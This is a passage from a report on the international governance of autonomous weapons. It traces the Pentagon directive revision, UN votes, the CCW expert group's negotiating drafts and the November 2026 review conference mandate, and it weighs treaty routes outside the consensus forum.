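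Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth to ask how the new Directive would keep American weapons from attacking American troops. Gallego warned that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause incidents, which could lead host countries to restrict American access to bases or airspace. Horowitz was less concerned about the rewritten Directive because he trusted the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons.

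Outside experts disagreed about what should change. Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposed treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That could bring more software under the Directive.

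The deadline passed on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so any changes are unknown. On 23 September, *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still treated revision as a proposal and described the two senior reviews in the 2023 text as current policy. Wood and Hamilton doubted that cutting bureaucracy would solve the underlying problem, because testing a machine-learning system can take longer than building its next version.

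A president can reopen the American rules with a single order, as critics of voluntary rules had warned. It is not yet known whether this order has weakened the rules, and the update could make them stricter.

Congress could make the rules harder to withdraw. The defence act for the 2026 fiscal year already contains a section on notification of waivers under the Directive, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The Senate's draft of the next act would go further by turning some of the Directive's testing rules into law and requiring the Pentagon to report to Congress on incidents involving autonomous weapons. A president could not repeal such a law alone, but because it would be domestic law, other countries could not hold the United States to it.

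### Verification and remedies

The Directive is public, but outsiders cannot check how the Pentagon applies it. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. The public therefore has no general way to learn whether a weapon passed, was exempt or received a waiver. The United States says it publishes its policies and supporting tools to encourage transparency. Other governments can copy the rules, but they cannot tell from these documents whether American forces follow them.

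A treaty would not automatically solve this problem, since compliance would be hard to check and governments that keep their own weapon reviews confidential would be unlikely to welcome foreign inspectors. Its advantage is clearer once a breach is discovered. Breaking a treaty is a wrongful act under international law, so other parties may demand that the state stop and make reparation, whereas other governments can only protest when a state breaks a political promise.

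### Whether voluntary rules displace a treaty

Stop Killer Robots noted that the United States announced its Declaration a week before a conference in Costa Rica, where Latin American and Caribbean leaders were expected to call for treaty negotiations. The timing may have been a coincidence, since the summit in The Hague was an obvious place to launch the Declaration. The conference went ahead, and treaty supporters kept campaigning. The United States says the Declaration complements the expert group's work and is independent of it.

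The risk that voluntary rules will displace a treaty is greater inside the CCW. Five years of work on a text that could not be binding would have occupied the expert group until 2031. Supporters of a treaty could have negotiated elsewhere. But the United States warned in 2024 that efforts without all interested states, or without consensus, might lead to "fragmentation", although its own Declaration was such an effort.

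### Leaving a treaty

Defenders of voluntary rules can reply that states also leave treaties or ignore them. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, citing the threat from Russia. If democracies with long records of supporting humanitarian law abandon a ban when they feel threatened, states might abandon a treaty on autonomous weapons for the same reason.

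Leaving a treaty, however, takes longer than rewriting a policy. A state that wants to leave the CCW or one of its protocols must give a year's notice. If it is fighting a war when the year ends, it remains bound until the war is over. By contrast, the deputy secretary of defense may waive the Pentagon's reviews when there is an urgent military need.

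## How the talks and votes have gone

After eight years of talks, the Sixth Review Conference met in December 2021 and ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Russia and the United States had opposed one, according to Amnesty International UK's *Geneva*. *The world just blew a ‘historic opportunity’ to stop killer robots* (Kahn, 2021) also names Britain, India and Israel as opponents. The parties told the expert group only to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts*, 2022), an instruction that a set of guidelines would have satisfied.

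Treaty supporters then put pressure on the objectors by winning votes in the UN General Assembly in New York, where no state has a veto, and by gathering a majority in Geneva behind a draft text. They hoped to turn the text into a treaty once the objectors dropped their opposition.

### Votes in the General Assembly

Draft resolutions on weapons go first to the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member. The committee's requests on autonomous weapons have become more demanding each year.

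| Resolution | Main request | Votes for, in committee | US vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | The Secretary-General should collect states' views and report on them | 164 | Yes |
| 79/62 (2024) | States should hold consultations in New York in 2025 | 161 | Yes |
| 2025 resolution | CCW parties should complete the elements of an instrument, with future negotiations in view | 156 | No |
| Draft of 29 October 2026 | CCW parties should "advance to negotiations on an instrument" | 163 | No |

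The United States switched its vote to "no" in 2025, the first year of President Trump's second term. The stronger request does not fully explain the change, because that year the United States also opposed a resolution on military AI similar to one it had supported in 2024. In explaining that vote, it said the resolution "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" of global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

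In October 2026, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea also voted against the draft on autonomous weapons. Nine states, including China, abstained, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

None of these votes binds the CCW, because the Assembly can only make recommendations and the convention's parties decide for themselves. At least 35 of the 163 states that voted yes in 2026 were not among the CCW's 128 parties. The draft also called for "an instrument" without saying that it had to be binding, so a government could vote for the draft and still oppose a treaty. Three weeks later in Geneva, only around 100 countries backed binding rules, according to Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

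The votes opened the debate to states outside the CCW. Stop Killer Robots counted 96 states at the New York consultations on 12 and 13 May 2025.

### From the rolling text to the September report

In Geneva, the expert group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, introduced a draft of possible elements during the second session of 2024 and revised it after each round of comments. Delegations called it the rolling text. They spent much of 2025 discussing how to describe the weapons and what human control over them should mean. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, recorded that China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the description.

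Support for negotiating on the basis of this text grew quickly. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to do so (Reaching Critical Will, 2025). By the end of the March 2026 session, after a group of African states joined, there were more than 70 (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). In September 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026) put the number at 76, 70 of them parties to the CCW.

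But the majority had to keep cutting its own text to preserve consensus. On 3 September 2026, with a day and a half left, the chair removed a paragraph that dealt with manufacturing, among other things. A December 2025 draft had provided that states "shall refrain" from making or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript, the chair cut the whole paragraph because neither "shall" nor "should" was acceptable. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have.

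Canada and South Korea said they could accept the revised draft as it stood. Switzerland called it the minimum and warned against further cuts. The American delegate approved of the draft's general approach and described the remaining work as "a technical exercise" to make sure the text stated the law accurately.

By the next day, that exercise had put the whole report at risk. Le Poidevin (2026) reports in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions, and that Washington had formally approached at least six governments to seek support for its position on the draft. A senior diplomat told Le Poidevin that the American position had hardened over the previous six months. Another saw the approaches as a sign that the United States wanted an agreement.

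### What the final draft lost

The group adopted its report that evening, 4 September. Three weeks later the Washington Post reported that American and Russian diplomats had spent nearly fifteen hours revising it in private on the last day. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) summarised the Post's findings, which drew on documents and three people familiar with the talks. The two delegations had reportedly removed a requirement that the weapons be predictable and reliable, a provision on ethical considerations, and a requirement that humans review targets identified by AI before an attack.

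The drafts and the public statements support most of this account:

- Brazil's delegate said that every earlier version had mentioned reliability and predictability. The draft of December 2025 used neither word, although it required commanders to be able to anticipate the weapons' effects. Ireland's delegate placed the two terms in the chair's text of 5 June 2026, and on 3 September Armenia's delegate still welcomed safeguards on reliability. The wording on reliability therefore seems to have disappeared in the last two days, as the Post reported.
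- The December draft asked for "due regard for ethical considerations". Ireland, Panama and Cuba all complained afterwards that the ethical language had gone.
- The reported rule on reviewing targets is harder to trace. The December draft wanted a human to assess legal obligations, particularly the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. A commander could arguably do that once, before launch, without checking each target.

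The final report also dropped a ban that could have mattered more than any of these. The December draft would have prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". Brazil, which regarded this rule as existing law, regretted its omission. The ICRC said a ban on unpredictable weapons had found broad support throughout the talks.

The American delegation attributed some of the gaps to a lack of time, saying the group had needed longer to decide when states should review modified weapons and to explain how IHL applies. Norway, which favours negotiations, also thought that several measures were not ready to include. But Austria's complaint about last-minute changes fits the Post's account better than it fits a simple lack of time. The talks were closed, so the public does not know which of the two governments asked for each deletion.

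The United States also made a concession. In March it refused the term "human control", but in September it accepted a report that calls for "control and human judgment". The earlier draft had "human judgement and control". In the new wording, "human" describes only the judgment, which may have made the phrase easier for the United States to accept.

### What governments wanted next

A few days later the parties met to prepare the review conference, and most of the main governments said what they wanted from it. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* transcript shows that they wanted very different things.

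Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion. It also said each state should decide for itself how to exercise human control. The United States asked for a multi-year mandate, with more meetings each year and subgroups on legal and technical questions. Israel stressed that the September report did not settle the nature of any future instrument, and offered to continue the discussion. India wanted enough time to deliberate further, opposed stigmatising the technology, and suggested that states compare how they apply the agreed elements at home. China supported developing rules within the convention but asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept.

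European governments differed on whether to seek a treaty. Austria and Ireland wanted to negotiate a protocol. Norway and Switzerland also wanted binding rules but were open to combining them with voluntary guidelines. France said that the next mandate could be for negotiations, but that it would work towards whatever could win consensus. Germany and Italy wanted to use the report as the basis for an instrument but did not insist that it be binding. Britain asked for a way forward with broad support and did not call for a treaty.

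### The Seventh Review Conference

Three proposals were on the table when the conference opened on 16 November 2026. Austria and six other states wanted a draft protocol within a year, and argued that negotiators could settle the remaining disputes as they went along. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on autonomous weapons, suggested two years, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The United States proposed its longer programme of work on a non-binding text. 日本時事新聞 compared these plans with the mandate that the parties finally adopted:

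| Plan | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | Protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | Protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided legal force | 2028 | 10 a year |

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. Much of the conference moved into informal, closed sessions. Russia had used the same method in November 2024, when it refused to confirm the rules for the annual meeting unless the other parties restricted observers (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). Such disputes use up time without requiring the objector to say anything about autonomous weapons.

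By the middle of the week 98 states had backed a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. About a dozen supported the one-year deadline, while a clear majority backed Schialer's plan to "negotiate" a "protocol" by 2028. Løvold followed what happened to those two words:

1. By Thursday evening delegations had put the main terms in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
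2. On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed negotiating a "framework protocol". Hardly anyone seemed to know what that meant, since the CCW is already a framework for protocols.
3. During the night the term became "protocol" again, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol". The next version dropped the presumption.
4. At about two in the morning the text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer settled whether the result would bind anyone.
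5. By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The talks ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November. Løvold supports a treaty and was reporting on closed meetings, but Reuters also described hours of argument over a few words.

Russia did most of the visible blocking. It reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and the head of its delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Løvold also blames the United States for weakening the text during the week, but the specific objections he reports from the last night are Russian. Because one objection is enough to block a text, it is unclear whether the United States would have blocked "negotiate" on its own.

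The United States did not get everything it asked for either. The group has two years instead of five, and it may recommend a binding protocol. But the mandate does not commit the United States to a treaty, and the group must adopt its report and its recommendation by consensus.

The parties also endorsed the September elements and gave the group a more concrete task. The group must now write the instrument itself, explain how IHL applies, and consider whether the law needs to be codified or developed further. Its first session under the new mandate starts on 1 March 2027.

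Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the outcome a significant achievement for humanitarian disarmament. A diplomat from a pro-treaty country told Reuters that it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". The ICRC considered it a missed opportunity.

### Routes round the veto

Some treaty supporters had given up on the CCW long before. Human Rights Watch (2022) argued that the forum was unlikely to produce a treaty because its members lacked a common purpose, decided by consensus, had no deadlines and sometimes excluded observers. After the November conference, Løvold also concluded that supporters would have to seek a treaty in another forum.

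The option closest to the existing talks is to use Article 8 of the CCW, which allows any party to propose a new protocol. If a majority of the parties agrees, the UN must convene a conference and invite every state, including those outside the convention. Stop Killer Robots puts that majority at 65 parties. The 70 that were ready to negotiate in September would be enough if they were also willing to force a conference on the United States and Russia. But opponents could argue that they would still have a veto over the final text, because Article 8 requires states to adopt a new protocol "in the same manner as this Convention", and states adopted the convention by consensus.

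The General Assembly could avoid that problem because it can open negotiations or adopt a treaty by vote. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons. Within days the Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons would need to pass a much stronger resolution than they have so far, since the 2026 draft still left the negotiations to the CCW. Some of the 163 governments that voted for that draft might not support a rival process.

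States can also negotiate outside the UN. Canada led talks that produced a ban on anti-personnel mines in 1997, and Norway led talks that produced a ban on cluster munitions in 2008. In both cases, CCW members had failed to agree on a ban. The governments that wanted one set their own deadline, and those that did not could stay away but could not stop the talks. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty.

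That absence is the main objection to leaving the CCW. Singapore's delegate said in September that binding rules could hardly be effective if the states most capable of making and using autonomous weapons did not join. Russia, India and South Africa also oppose parallel talks, although South Africa wants a negotiating mandate. Supporters of a treaty are therefore divided over where to negotiate it, and the new mandate gives the hesitant ones a reason to wait until 2028.

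Human Rights Watch (2023) replies that a treaty can influence governments that never sign it, by setting a norm and stigmatizing the weapon. The history of mines and cluster munitions partly supports this argument. The United States almost entirely stopped using anti-personnel mines after 1991, without joining the ban. But it sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and approved supplies of anti-personnel mines in 2024, so the stigma did not stop it from arming an ally at war with them. The stigma may be even weaker for autonomous weapons, because a photograph of a wrecked drone does not show whether a person or the software chose its target.

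Staying in the CCW would not guarantee that the military powers take part either, since they could let a protocol pass and then decline to join it. Even the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers had only 111 parties in May 2026. Those governments might find a text easier to accept later if they have helped to write it in the CCW, but they can also weaken it while they write it.
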